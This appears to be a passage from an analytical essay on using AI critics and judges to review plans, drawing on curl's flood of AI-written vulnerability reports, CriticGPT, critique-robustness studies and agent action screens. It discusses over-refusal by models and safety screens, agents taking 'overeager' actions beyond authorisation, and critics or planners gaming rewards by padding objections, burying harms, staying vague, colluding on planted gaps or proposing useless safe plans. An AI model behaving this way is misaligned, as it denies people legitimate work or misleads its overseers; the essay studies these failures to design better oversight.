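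| Objections filed | Real omissions on the list, on average | Real omissions the board confirms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The longer lists contain more real omissions, but the board finds fewer of them. If the board can check k objections and the critic files n, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ of being real, the average number confirmed is

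- p₁ + … + pₙ, if n is at most k
- (k/n) × (p₁ + … + pₙ), if n is larger than k

Once the list is longer than k, the result depends only on the average quality of the list, and any objection weaker than the average lowers it.

True objections also reduce each other's chance of being confirmed. If all nine were true, the board would still confirm four, but the chance that the gap in allergy warnings was among them would be only 44%.

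If the critic sorts its list honestly, the board can check the top four objections and ignore the rest. If the board has to do the sorting, it must read every objection, which leaves less time for checking. Suppose it has four hours, and each objection takes 10 minutes to read and 50 to check. Four objections leave time for four checks, and nine leave time for three. Adding five fabricated objections to the nine leaves time for two. Even if the board always sorts perfectly, it confirms 3.0, 2.4 and 1.7 real omissions respectively.

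### Several critics and one judge

A single critic may have a reason to keep its list short. Suppose it earns 10 for each confirmed objection and loses 5 for each rejected one, and the board scores only the objections it checks. Filing the best four earns 25 on average. Adding the fifth lowers this to 22, because the fifth is sometimes checked in place of a better one.

Now suppose ten critics each file four different objections of the same quality, and the board still checks only four in total. Each critic expects to earn 2.5. If only one critic adds its fifth objection, it expects to earn 2.68, because most of the objections it displaces belong to the others. Each critic therefore gains by taking more of the board's shared attention, but if all ten add a fifth objection, each expects to earn only 2.2, and the board confirms 2.8 real omissions on average instead of 3.

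### Paid reports to curl

Something like this happened to curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years.

In April 2019 the curl project began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities submitted through the reporting platform HackerOne. By the start of 2024 the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds described neither, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly.

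Language models made bad reports harder to dismiss. In December 2023 somebody reported a memory error in neat English, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding any such error, asked where it was, and got several invented answers before closing the report that afternoon. He concluded that worthless reports waste more time the better they look.

According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year by July 2025 were obvious AI-generated junk, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine. Every report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

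*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the programme paid a total of over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. The confirmation rate was above 15% in earlier years but fell below 5% in 2025. The programme stopped paying on 31 January 2026. According to the new policy, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people too strong a reason to invent problems.

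The filing rule for absolute pay predicts this. curl charged nothing for a rejected report, so any report was worth sending if it took little enough effort. At $1,150 per vulnerability, a report with a 1% chance of confirmation was worth about $11.50 to its author. That was too little for a day's work but might be enough for a few minutes with a chatbot. The same report took curl between 1.5 and 12 hours of work.

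Payment can't be the whole explanation, though. HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise for other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the cause but didn't know why curl was affected more than the others.

### Unpaid reports, and more of them

Reports dropped sharply in February 2026. That month curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which may partly explain the drop. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, and the reports came back.

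The reports curl received after it ended the bounty were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, the confirmation rate was back at 15–16%, and a larger share of the remaining reports described real bugs that weren't security problems. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Stenberg said that curl had changed nothing, but the tools had changed. So ending the bounty may have discouraged some fabrication, but it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

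By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the whole life of the bounty. The people finding them still had incentives, since some wanted public credit and others worked for companies that sell or promote AI security tools.

The better reports were more exhausting to handle. One Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, which Stenberg compared in his weekly email with two months' worth two years earlier. He was spending almost all his working time on reports, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. According to the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, each issue takes hours to days of work, and higher-quality reports take longer. After confirming a vulnerability, maintainers still have to fix it, find out when the mistake first appeared, and publish an advisory, whereas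 a refuted report needs no further work.

curl took the whole of July off from vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes this as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to improving the program. When reporting reopened, only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, instead of the avalanche they had feared. But the relief didn't last. By late October about ten reports were arriving each day. If each took as much work as in 2025, ten would need between 15 and 120 hours, from a team of seven.

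A higher confirmation rate therefore doesn't mean less work. When 5% of reports were confirmed, curl had to assess about 20 for every real vulnerability. In 2026, at 15%, it had to assess fewer than seven, but the work still took far more time in total because the number of reports had grown so much.

The curl maintainers also could not ignore the flood of reports. On 15 September they received a report of a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first vulnerability they had rated high severity since 2023. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A researcher at Anthropic had found the flaw with the company's new OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities.

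### Forty-five findings in one email

On 5 November the same service sent curl an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| curl's assessment | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. The scanner rated one finding as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The curl project lowered the medium one to low and accepted four others.

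Most of these claims were exaggerated rather than fabricated. Of the 45, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. The critic's reward would depend almost entirely on how the judge treated the other 36. With 10 points for a confirmed claim and −5 for a rejected one, the scan would score −150 if the judge confirmed only vulnerabilities and 390 if it confirmed every real bug. With 10 points for a vulnerability, 1 for an ordinary bug, and −5 for each of the four remaining claims, it would score 66.

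The 80% share of ordinary bugs was well above the average of about 43% for reports to curl earlier in the year. Part of the difference may be due to the judge, since curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and was dismissing more of the far-fetched ones.

An earlier scan had a similar result. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 issues. A week later, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg also says researchers practically never understate the problems they report. If that holds for critics of plans, a judge should expect most errors about severity to be overstatements.

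The ordinary bugs were worth fixing, but few were urgent. Users tend to report problems they have run into, while the AI findings were often theoretical. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed, and the team had not yet looked at 23 further bugs that came with the 45 findings. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Withdrawing would save a lot of work, but the same service had reported the serious flaw in September.

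### How a board differs from curl

A board would have a harder time checking objections than curl's maintainers have checking bug reports. Many of the AI-written reports include a small program that triggers the bug, so the maintainers can watch the failure happen. No such program can show that a tired nurse would miss an allergy. Each objection to a plan could take longer to settle, and the answer would be less certain.

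curl is also under less time pressure than the hospital. It can leave a minor bug for a later release, and the fix will still be useful. If the hospital moves its records on Saturday, an objection that the board reaches on Monday is too late to prevent anything. The board can postpone the move, but then a critic could delay any plan just by filing a lot of objections.

In other ways the board is better off than curl. The hospital chooses its critics and can limit how many objections each one files, whereas anybody can report to curl, and a reporter with a bad record can open a new account. The hospital can also drop objections that are true but trivial after a quick look, such as the one about password resets, while somebody should probably still fix a trivial bug in curl.

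### Longer critiques and AI judges

A long critique can mislead an AI judge, even though the judge doesn't get tired. When Kenton and colleagues did early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured wordy arguments.

The researchers then told the critic to stay within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess. If the penalty were 0.01 per word, for example, 25 extra words would cancel the gain from changing two of the judge's eight votes. The critic stopped winning by writing more under all three limits, and the planner's peak accuracy was similar across them. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the game, but the planner's accuracy stayed stable.

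Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. They also acknowledge that the limits may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle point, even when a longer explanation would have helped the judge. "Allergy warnings will be off for 36 hours" fits easily into 50 words, but an explanation of how a mismatch between two databases turns the warnings off may not, especially if the critic must also quote the schedule and suggest a test. A board could leave quotations out of the word count, since a program can check that they are genuine.

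A word limit also doesn't directly limit the number of claims. A critic with a 100-word limit could make one well-supported objection or ten bare assertions.

OpenAI controlled the number of claims more directly in CriticGPT. As *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* explains, each critique consists of highlighted passages of code, with a comment on what is wrong with each. After training, the team used a search procedure to choose how many highlights to include:

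1. Force the critic to begin a highlight, and generate four versions of what follows.
2. Keep the two versions that score highest with the reward model used to train the critic.
3. Make each of these continue with another highlight, again in four versions, and repeat until there have been four rounds.
4. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, choose the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of highlights.

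Suppose one critique has three highlights and a reward score of 2.0, and another has five highlights and a reward score of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.2 per highlight, the shorter critique wins by 2.6 to 2.4, but with a bonus of 0.4, the longer one wins by 3.4 to 3.2. Every highlight earns the bonus, true or false, so only the reward score discourages padding.

The team could change the bonus to make the same trained model average two, three, four or five highlights per critique, and so choose a balance between recall and precision. Without the search, the critic had high precision but lower recall. Applying the same search to ordinary ChatGPT made its critiques more complete, but they were never very precise. The usual version of CriticGPT averaged four highlights, but OpenAI didn't know which balance would help human reviewers most.

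The limited-attention model suggests setting the bonus according to the judge's workload. When the judge has time to spare, a positive bonus brings in more uncertain objections. When the judge is overloaded, the bonus should be negative, so that each objection has to be good enough to justify the time it takes to check.

People can also do some of the filtering. When contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft, they often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as complete as the model's and contained fewer invented problems. But a board reviewing dozens of objections would probably have to work faster than the contractors did.

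### When the judge stops reading

The board might give every objection less attention, instead of checking some properly and skipping the others. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. When most bedside monitor alarms are false or need no action, staff respond more slowly to all of them, including the real ones.

People who supervise AI agents can develop a similar habit when an agent asks for permission before each action. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous and a supervisor gets 20 a day. Approving everything unread would let a dangerous action through about once every ten days, and on the other days it would save time with no visible harm. Asking for permission more often can therefore leave the supervisor with less control.

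When a critic is paid per claim, a tired judge can change which claims are profitable. In the earlier example, the moderate judge confirmed 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so any charge between 2.5 and 20 would make only true claims profitable. If a heavy workload changes these rates to 50% and 40%, the charge must be between 6.7 and 8. At the old charge of 5, a false claim that used to lose 2 on average now gains 1. A critic could therefore make false claims profitable by filing enough objections to tire the judge.

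Fatigue can also make a judge stricter, so that it rejects true claims more often and an honest critic receives less reward. The curl project raised its standard openly and deliberately, for good reasons, but a critic trained on the old standard would have received more penalties for the same reports. Stenberg's figures don't show whether tired maintainers also made more mistakes.

A developer could estimate k by mixing known true and known false objections into workloads of different sizes and finding the size at which the judge's error rates begin to rise. An AI judge can assess each objection in a separate run, so its k depends mostly on the compute budget. People still have to decide what to do about the objections it confirms.

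### Caps, rankings, deposits and reputation

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of objections. In the opening example, a limit of four gives the board the best result in the table. But if the plan has six serious omissions, the cap hides at least two of them. It also encourages the critic to pack several harms into one objection, and it does little when there are many critics, since ten critics limited to four objections each can still file 40.

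curl uses a rolling cap for proposed changes to its code. Since October, no contributor may have more than two open at once, but anybody can submit another when one is finished. A board could let a critic file its next objection as soon as the board has settled an earlier one. Nothing would then be permanently hidden, provided that the board doesn't approve the plan before the critic has finished.

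Reducing the reward for each successive claim is more flexible than a cap. Suppose confirmed claims on a plan earn 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points in the order the critic files them, and each rejected claim loses 5. The critic then needs to be at least 56% sure to file a fourth claim and 71% sure to file a fifth. In the opening example, it would file the fourth claim, which it is 60% sure of, and omit the fifth, which it is 50% sure of. If it were certain of a fifth harm, it would still report it, which a cap would prevent. However, the scheme gives the critic a reason to save objections for the next draft, and a serious harm that it is only half sure of could go unreported unless the reward also rises with severity.

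Ranking by severity lets the board start with what matters most. It can work even if the critic exaggerates, as long as it exaggerates everything evenly, because the order stays the same. In the scan of curl, the one finding rated medium was a real vulnerability, but only four of the 44 rated low were. That is a single case, and checking only the top finding would have missed the other four.

curl now sorts its own reports by severity. Since 26 October it has asked people to submit low and medium ones in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to keep only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were quick to place below high. The cost is that attackers can read about the minor flaws before users have the fix. A board could similarly send minor objections to the staff concerned and keep its own time for the serious ones, though a critic would then have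 more reason to exaggerate in order to reach the board.

A critic could put down a deposit with each objection and get it back if the objection is good, which works much like the charge for rejected claims. curl considered this in 2025 and again when it ended the bounty, and declined both times. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile in an open project and would keep out some people with real findings. Collecting money from many countries and handling disputed payments would also have added work. These problems matter much less for an AI critic, whose deposit can be a number in its training reward, but they would apply if the hospital also invited objections from patients or nurses.

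Reputation did little to stop curl's bad reports, because people whose standing fell could open new accounts. It has worked better for reporters who stay. AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI security platform, says that after nearly a year of credible reports, Stenberg asked it to review all of curl's code. Of the 29 findings it submitted in August, curl judged 28 valid, and 24 became published vulnerabilities. These figures come from the company, but its announcement also quotes Stenberg praising the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people who support the platform. Their review may explain why AISLE's confirmation rate was so much higher than the November scan's 11%.

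A hospital can keep a record of each critic's reliability and check claims from the most reliable critics first. Copies of one model should share a record so that a developer can't escape a bad one by starting another copy, and a retrained model should have to build its record again. The board should use the record only to decide what to check first, and should hide both the record and the critic's identity from whoever judges the claim. It should also weight the record by severity, because a critic could otherwise build a perfect record by reporting minor problems such as password resets.

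## When objections cause sound plans to be refused

After the hospital's board confirms an objection, it still has to decide what to do about the plan. If it refuses every plan with a confirmed omission, it can refuse sound plans over trivial effects, because no description lists everything. Moving a pharmacy's records, for example, means new passwords, new menus and new forms. If a sound plan leaves out 20 trivial effects and the critic has a 10% chance of finding each one, the critic will find at least one in 88% of such plans. A more thorough critic would push refusals close to 100%, even if all its claims were true.

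### Four sound plans for each harmful one

Suppose that 10% of plans are harmful, and that the critic objects to 90% of those and to 40% of the sound ones. For 1,000 plans, that gives:

| | Harmful plans | Sound plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Critic doesn't object | 10 | 540 | 550 |

Only one in five of the critic's objections concerns a harmful plan. A board that refuses every plan the critic objects to rejects 360 sound plans to stop 90 harmful ones. The critic is more than twice as likely to object to a harmful plan as to a sound one, but there are nine times as many sound plans.

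Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the few harmful plans the critic misses. If the critic objected to every harmful plan, the share of its objections that were to harmful plans would rise only from 20% to 22%. If it objected to 10% of sound plans instead of 40%, that share would rise to half. The problem gets worse when harmful plans are rarer. If only 1% of plans were harmful, the board would refuse 44 sound plans for each harmful one it stopped with the original critic.

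Whether that is too many depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the plan is harmful, H the loss if a harmful plan goes ahead, and B the benefit lost if the board refuses a sound one. Refusing beats accepting when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected benefit lost:

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + H).

In an earlier example, the move was worth −50 to the hospital with the gap in allergy warnings, 20 without it, and 0 if the board cancelled. With those values, the board should refuse if p, the probability that the plan is harmful, is above 29%. An unchecked objection brings p only to 20%. If the moderate judge from earlier sections checks the objection, and objections are true for harmful plans and false for sound ones, confirmation raises p to 47% and rejection lowers it to 9%. So the board should refuse after a confirmed objection, but not after an unchecked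 one.

### Right answers abandoned under criticism

This calculation assumes that the judge weighs the objection sensibly, but criticism can also make a judge doubt a correct opinion. As the MATS team's debates went on longer, the judge rejected more correct proposals. Elasky and colleagues' critics, however, were free to agree, and their judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

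Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, measured how critiques affect models' answers. Each model answered a question, read a critique and answered again. The auditor that wrote the critiques didn't know the right answers and could only check whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. The main test used 1,000 questions about cause and effect, each with a trap such as a hidden common cause. A judge model scored the answers from before and after the critique.

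The results depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o scored the responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers, but criticism corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled. When the stronger GPT-5.2 scored the same responses, Claude abandoned 33.3%, and criticism spoiled 11 more answers than it corrected. Criticism helped four of the five models according to GPT-4o and only one, Llama 3.3 70B, according to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gave Llama a lower rate of abandoned answers than GPT-4o did (12.7% versus 23.4%), so it wasn't simply a harsher judge. All five models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a developer who relies on one judge could easily be wrong about whether a critic helps.

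The auditor's tone also affected the results. On a subset of the causal questions, a stern auditor got the models to correct 34 more wrong answers than a polite one did, but also to abandon 49 more right ones. On maths problems with a misleading hint, however, the polite auditor did more damage. In the published examples, the polite auditor kept drawing attention to the hint.

In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted a causal claim, then rejected it after a stern critique, on the grounds that it couldn't prove the claim with complete certainty. A board that requires that kind of proof will refuse every plan.

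*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that models dropped right answers when the critique told them they had "previously evaluated incorrectly". Without that cue, criticism of their reasoning caused no such losses in either of the two models tested this way. Some of the paper's rates come from only 20 right answers per model, but the finding fits Brown and colleagues' result that judges defer less when asked to check than when told there is a fault.

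Training can reduce the problem, though not reliably. *ReCrit* found that criticism lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, from 51.2% to 48.8% on biology questions. The model abandoned about one in seven of its right answers. Training with the paper's reward scheme, described earlier, raised the share of questions on which a smaller model corrected a wrong answer from 2.8% to 13.5%, averaged over three sciences. The share on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one also rose, from 2.7% to 4.6%, but only after the researchers added a separate module to decide the final answer.

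The researchers also varied the penalty for staying wrong. A small penalty led to more corrections, but a larger one led to fewer corrections and more abandoned right answers. Similarly, a judge penalised heavily for every missed harm might refuse more plans without getting better at recognising the harmful ones.

### How often AI systems refuse harmless work

Researchers call the rejection of acceptable requests or plans over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design tasks, which ranged from harmless to potentially dangerous. Refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%.

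Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate is a poor measure of judgement, and prefer to subtract the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything then scores zero. If the board always followed the critic in the base-rate example, the critic would score 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The best model, Grok 4.20, scored 0.79 but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors without getting better at detecting risky tasks.

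A separate screening system can cause more refusals than the model it protects. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another screen, which checks actions the company's coding agent is about to take. A fast filter, which the developers told to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check that reasons about each flagged action cut this to 0.4%. But the share of missed "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user authorised, rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52.

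The second check in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) worked less well. It cleared only 23 of 73 harmless actions that an earlier check had flagged, and about a third of harmless tasks remained flagged. *StepGuard* (2026) sorted 307 false alarms by cause. In 43.6% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose, and in 25.7% the agent had safely handled something suspicious. A critic of hospital plans could make the same mistakes by objecting to any use of patient records or by reporting a danger that the plan already prevents.

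### Why a plan is different from an action

Wrongly blocking one action usually does little harm. When Anthropic's screen blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) likewise points out that a false alarm in a check on file edits and similar actions wastes a step but leaves everything intact. False blocks would be much more serious if each one ended the whole job. If errors were independent, a job of 50 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of at least one false block at a rate of 0.4% per action, and a 99% chance at 8.5%.

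Some blocks do prevent agents from finishing harmless tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's actions against formal rules. In its medical tasks, the rules denied patient registration in every harmless case, and most later steps failed because there was no patient on record. *AgentGuard* (2026) screens the actions of coding agents. Reviewers counted 129 runs that became safer, 100 of them with no loss of harmless work. But 55 runs did lose harmless work, which the paper attributes mainly to agents giving up after a block when they could have continued.

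Refusing the hospital's plan is closer to these failures, since the hospital loses the whole move. The board's task is also harder, because it has to forecast what a plan will do, whereas a screen can often recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its screen so that the agent can't use them to influence the screen's decisions, but a board can't judge a plan without reading the planner's description.

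According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. These figures don't show how many of the rejected plans were sound, and rejecting a coding plan usually just means asking for another.

### What planners learn from refusals

Frequent refusals also change what planners propose. In the base-rate example, a planner that removes a harm from its plan raises the chance of acceptance from 10% to 60%. If the critic objected to 85% of sound plans, removing the harm would raise the chance only to 15%, and the planner would have more reason to look for an easier way to get approval.

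The planner could pad the plan with a list of 200 side effects, from new login screens to the colour of the labels, and put "alert functions will run in transitional mode" at number 143. The plan would then technically disclose the gap in allergy warnings, so the critic would earn nothing for reporting it. A board that closely reads 20 items picked at random has a 10% chance of reading that one, and might not understand it if it does.

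The developer can respond by counting a consequence as disclosed only if a reader learns of it from the description. A fresh judge reads the description and answers a question such as "Will allergy warnings appear on Saturday night?" If the judge answers wrongly, the gap counts as omitted, even if it appears somewhere in the list. The critic could abuse this rule by asking about obscure details, so the board should limit the questions to harms that could change its decision.

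A planner can also avoid objections by being vague. If the plan promises a move "in the coming months, with appropriate safeguards", the critic has no schedule to cite, and a board that requires evidence will reject the objection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, found that screens that checked a household robot's whole plan wrongly stopped 18–27% of safe tasks, compared with 3–18% for screens that checked only the request. Detail may give a screen more to object to, and if so, planners would learn to leave it out. The board can counter this by refusing to consider a plan until it gives dates and names the systems involved.

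The planner's most damaging response may be to propose only safe, useless plans, such as a study of possible suppliers. Suppose the board accepts 60% of sound plans to move the records and 95% of plans for a study. A planner rewarded for acceptance will propose the study. But if a sound move is worth 20 to the hospital and a study is worth 1, the hospital gains an average of 12 from each sound move proposed and less than 1 from each study. The critic would appear to be succeeding because the planner would stop proposing harmful plans, but it would stop proposing useful ones too. Multiplying the planner's reward by the value of the accepted plan would fix this, but it would also give the planner a reason to overstate that value.

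### Comparing the plan with its alternatives

A board that looks only at the plan's faults is implicitly comparing it with a faultless alternative. Suppose the old pharmacy system crashes for about ten hours a month and shows no allergy warnings while it is down. The hospital would then lose about 120 hours of warnings a year by doing nothing, compared with 36 hours during the move. Refusing the plan because of the 36-hour gap would leave patients without warnings for longer. The original plan still isn't acceptable, because a third option, moving while the old system keeps issuing warnings, is better than both.

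This comparison works only if every option gets the same scrutiny. A hostile critic has examined the plan, but usually nobody has looked for the omitted consequences of refusing it, so refusal looks harmless. The board should therefore reward the critic for finding harms in each option, including refusal.

The planner can game the comparison by exaggerating how often the old system crashes, or by offering only bad alternatives. Rewarding the critic for reporting a better option that the planner left out would discourage this. The critic could then invent attractive options, such as a cheaper supplier with no gap, so it should have to name the supplier and give a price. Even then, the board never sees how the options it rejects would have turned out, so the lies about unchosen options described earlier are still possible.

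### Accepting with changes

Instead of refusing the move, the board could approve it on condition that the old system keeps showing allergy warnings until the new one passes a test. This keeps the benefit of 20 and avoids the loss of 50. A condition can also help when the board is unsure whether the plan is harmful. If there is a 20% chance that it is, going ahead is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 on average, and refusing is worth 0. A test that settles the question at a loss of 1 lets the board go ahead only if the plan is sound, which is worth 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 on average.

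Screens for AI agents already use verdicts of this kind. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one that can pass an action, block it or send it back with corrections. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

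Second chances also help bad plans. The critic in the base-rate example misses 10% of harmful plans. If a planner can reword a harmful plan and submit it up to five times, and the critic's chance of missing it is independent each time, the plan gets through 41% of the time. Anthropic's screen stops the agent and calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's also stops an agent after repeated denials. The hospital's board could likewise limit resubmissions, and carry confirmed objections over to each new version so that the planner has to answer them.

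A planner could also submit careless drafts and leave the critic to fix them, or meet a condition in name only, for example by showing the warnings on a single screen in the basement. The board can discourage careless drafts by lowering the planner's reward for each serious gap in the first version. It can prevent empty compliance by stating the condition as a result, such as a warning appearing on every ward when staff enter a test prescription. The critic might also attach so many conditions that the move is no longer worth making, so the board should weigh the burden of each condition against the harm it prevents.

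### Paying for amendments and charging for refusals

The board could reward the critic for proposing the change. Training critics on repairs has already shown modest benefits, but a reward for amending a plan needs a baseline. Suppose the critic receives a tenth of the value its amendment adds. If keeping the old warnings running raises the plan's value from −50 to 20, the critic receives 7. If the gap had been twice as harmful, the critic would have received 14, so a planner and critic who cooperate have a reason to plant large gaps and then repair them.

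If the critic's reward is measured from the best the board could have done without the amendment, larger gaps no longer earn more. The board could always have cancelled the plan, for a value of 0, so the amendment earns 2 however bad the planted gap was. A planted gap still earns the critic more than a sound plan would, so the planner should also lose something for each gap. Amendments need checking as well, because they can have omitted consequences too, like the harmful fix proposed in November's scan of curl.

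Another option is to charge the critic for the value lost when its objection stops a sound plan. If it gains a tenth of the harm avoided when the board stops a harmful plan, and loses a tenth of the benefit when the board stops a sound one, it should object only when

p × 5 > (1 − p) × 2,

which again means when p is above 29%. The critic's threshold then matches the board's. It would report the warning gap, and it would no longer gain by getting the repaired plan cancelled over an invented sale of records.

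But the planner can use this penalty to discourage the critic from objecting. If the planner claims that the move is worth 200 instead of 20, the critic's threshold for objecting rises to 80%. The board therefore has to set the value itself. It also has to know that the plan it refused was sound, which it usually can't observe. In training, the developer can mix in old plans from other hospitals that turned out well and penalize the critic when its objections cause one of them to be refused.

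The penalty can also fall on the wrong party. If the critic accurately reports the password resets and a nervous board cancels the move, the critic loses 2 and may keep quiet next time. It would be better to penalize the critic only for false or inflated claims. If the judge is a model in training, it can be penalized for overreacting to true claims.

### When the harm can't be undone

For some harms, safety justifies all these refusals. Suppose a harmful plan would kill a patient, and the hospital puts that loss at 1,000, while a sound plan is still worth 20. The threshold falls from 29% to 2%. Refusing on an unchecked objection then blocks four sound plans, worth 80 in total, for each loss of 1,000 it prevents. Even if only 1% of plans are harmful, it blocks 44 sound plans, worth 880, for each loss prevented, so refusing is still slightly better.

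Engineers often apply stricter rules to irreversible actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a controller that lets a robot take an irreversible action only after its sensors have confirmed every precondition. The paper proves that this works however wrong the robot's AI planner is, provided that the sensors are right. The robot may try reversible actions on mistaken assumptions, because these waste only a limited amount of time. Anthropic's screen for coding agents also focuses on irreversible or destructive actions, and the company designed it never to approve some kinds, such as sending out a user's secrets.

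The hospital could divide its move in the same way. Copying the database, training staff and rehearsing the switch are easy to reverse, so they can go ahead while objections are still open. But the board should require proof that the new warnings work before anyone turns off the old ones, because turning them back on wouldn't undo an injury that happened while they were off. A false objection would then delay one step instead of ending the whole project.

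A rule that is strict about permanent harm gives the critic a reason to call every harm permanent. The board can ask the critic to say exactly what staff couldn't reverse, and after which step. Refusing a sound plan can also do permanent harm. If the old system's crashes also injure patients, a sound move might be worth 100 instead of 20. The loss from a harmful plan would then be ten times the benefit of a sound one, which would still justify losing four sound plans for each harmful one stopped, but not 44.
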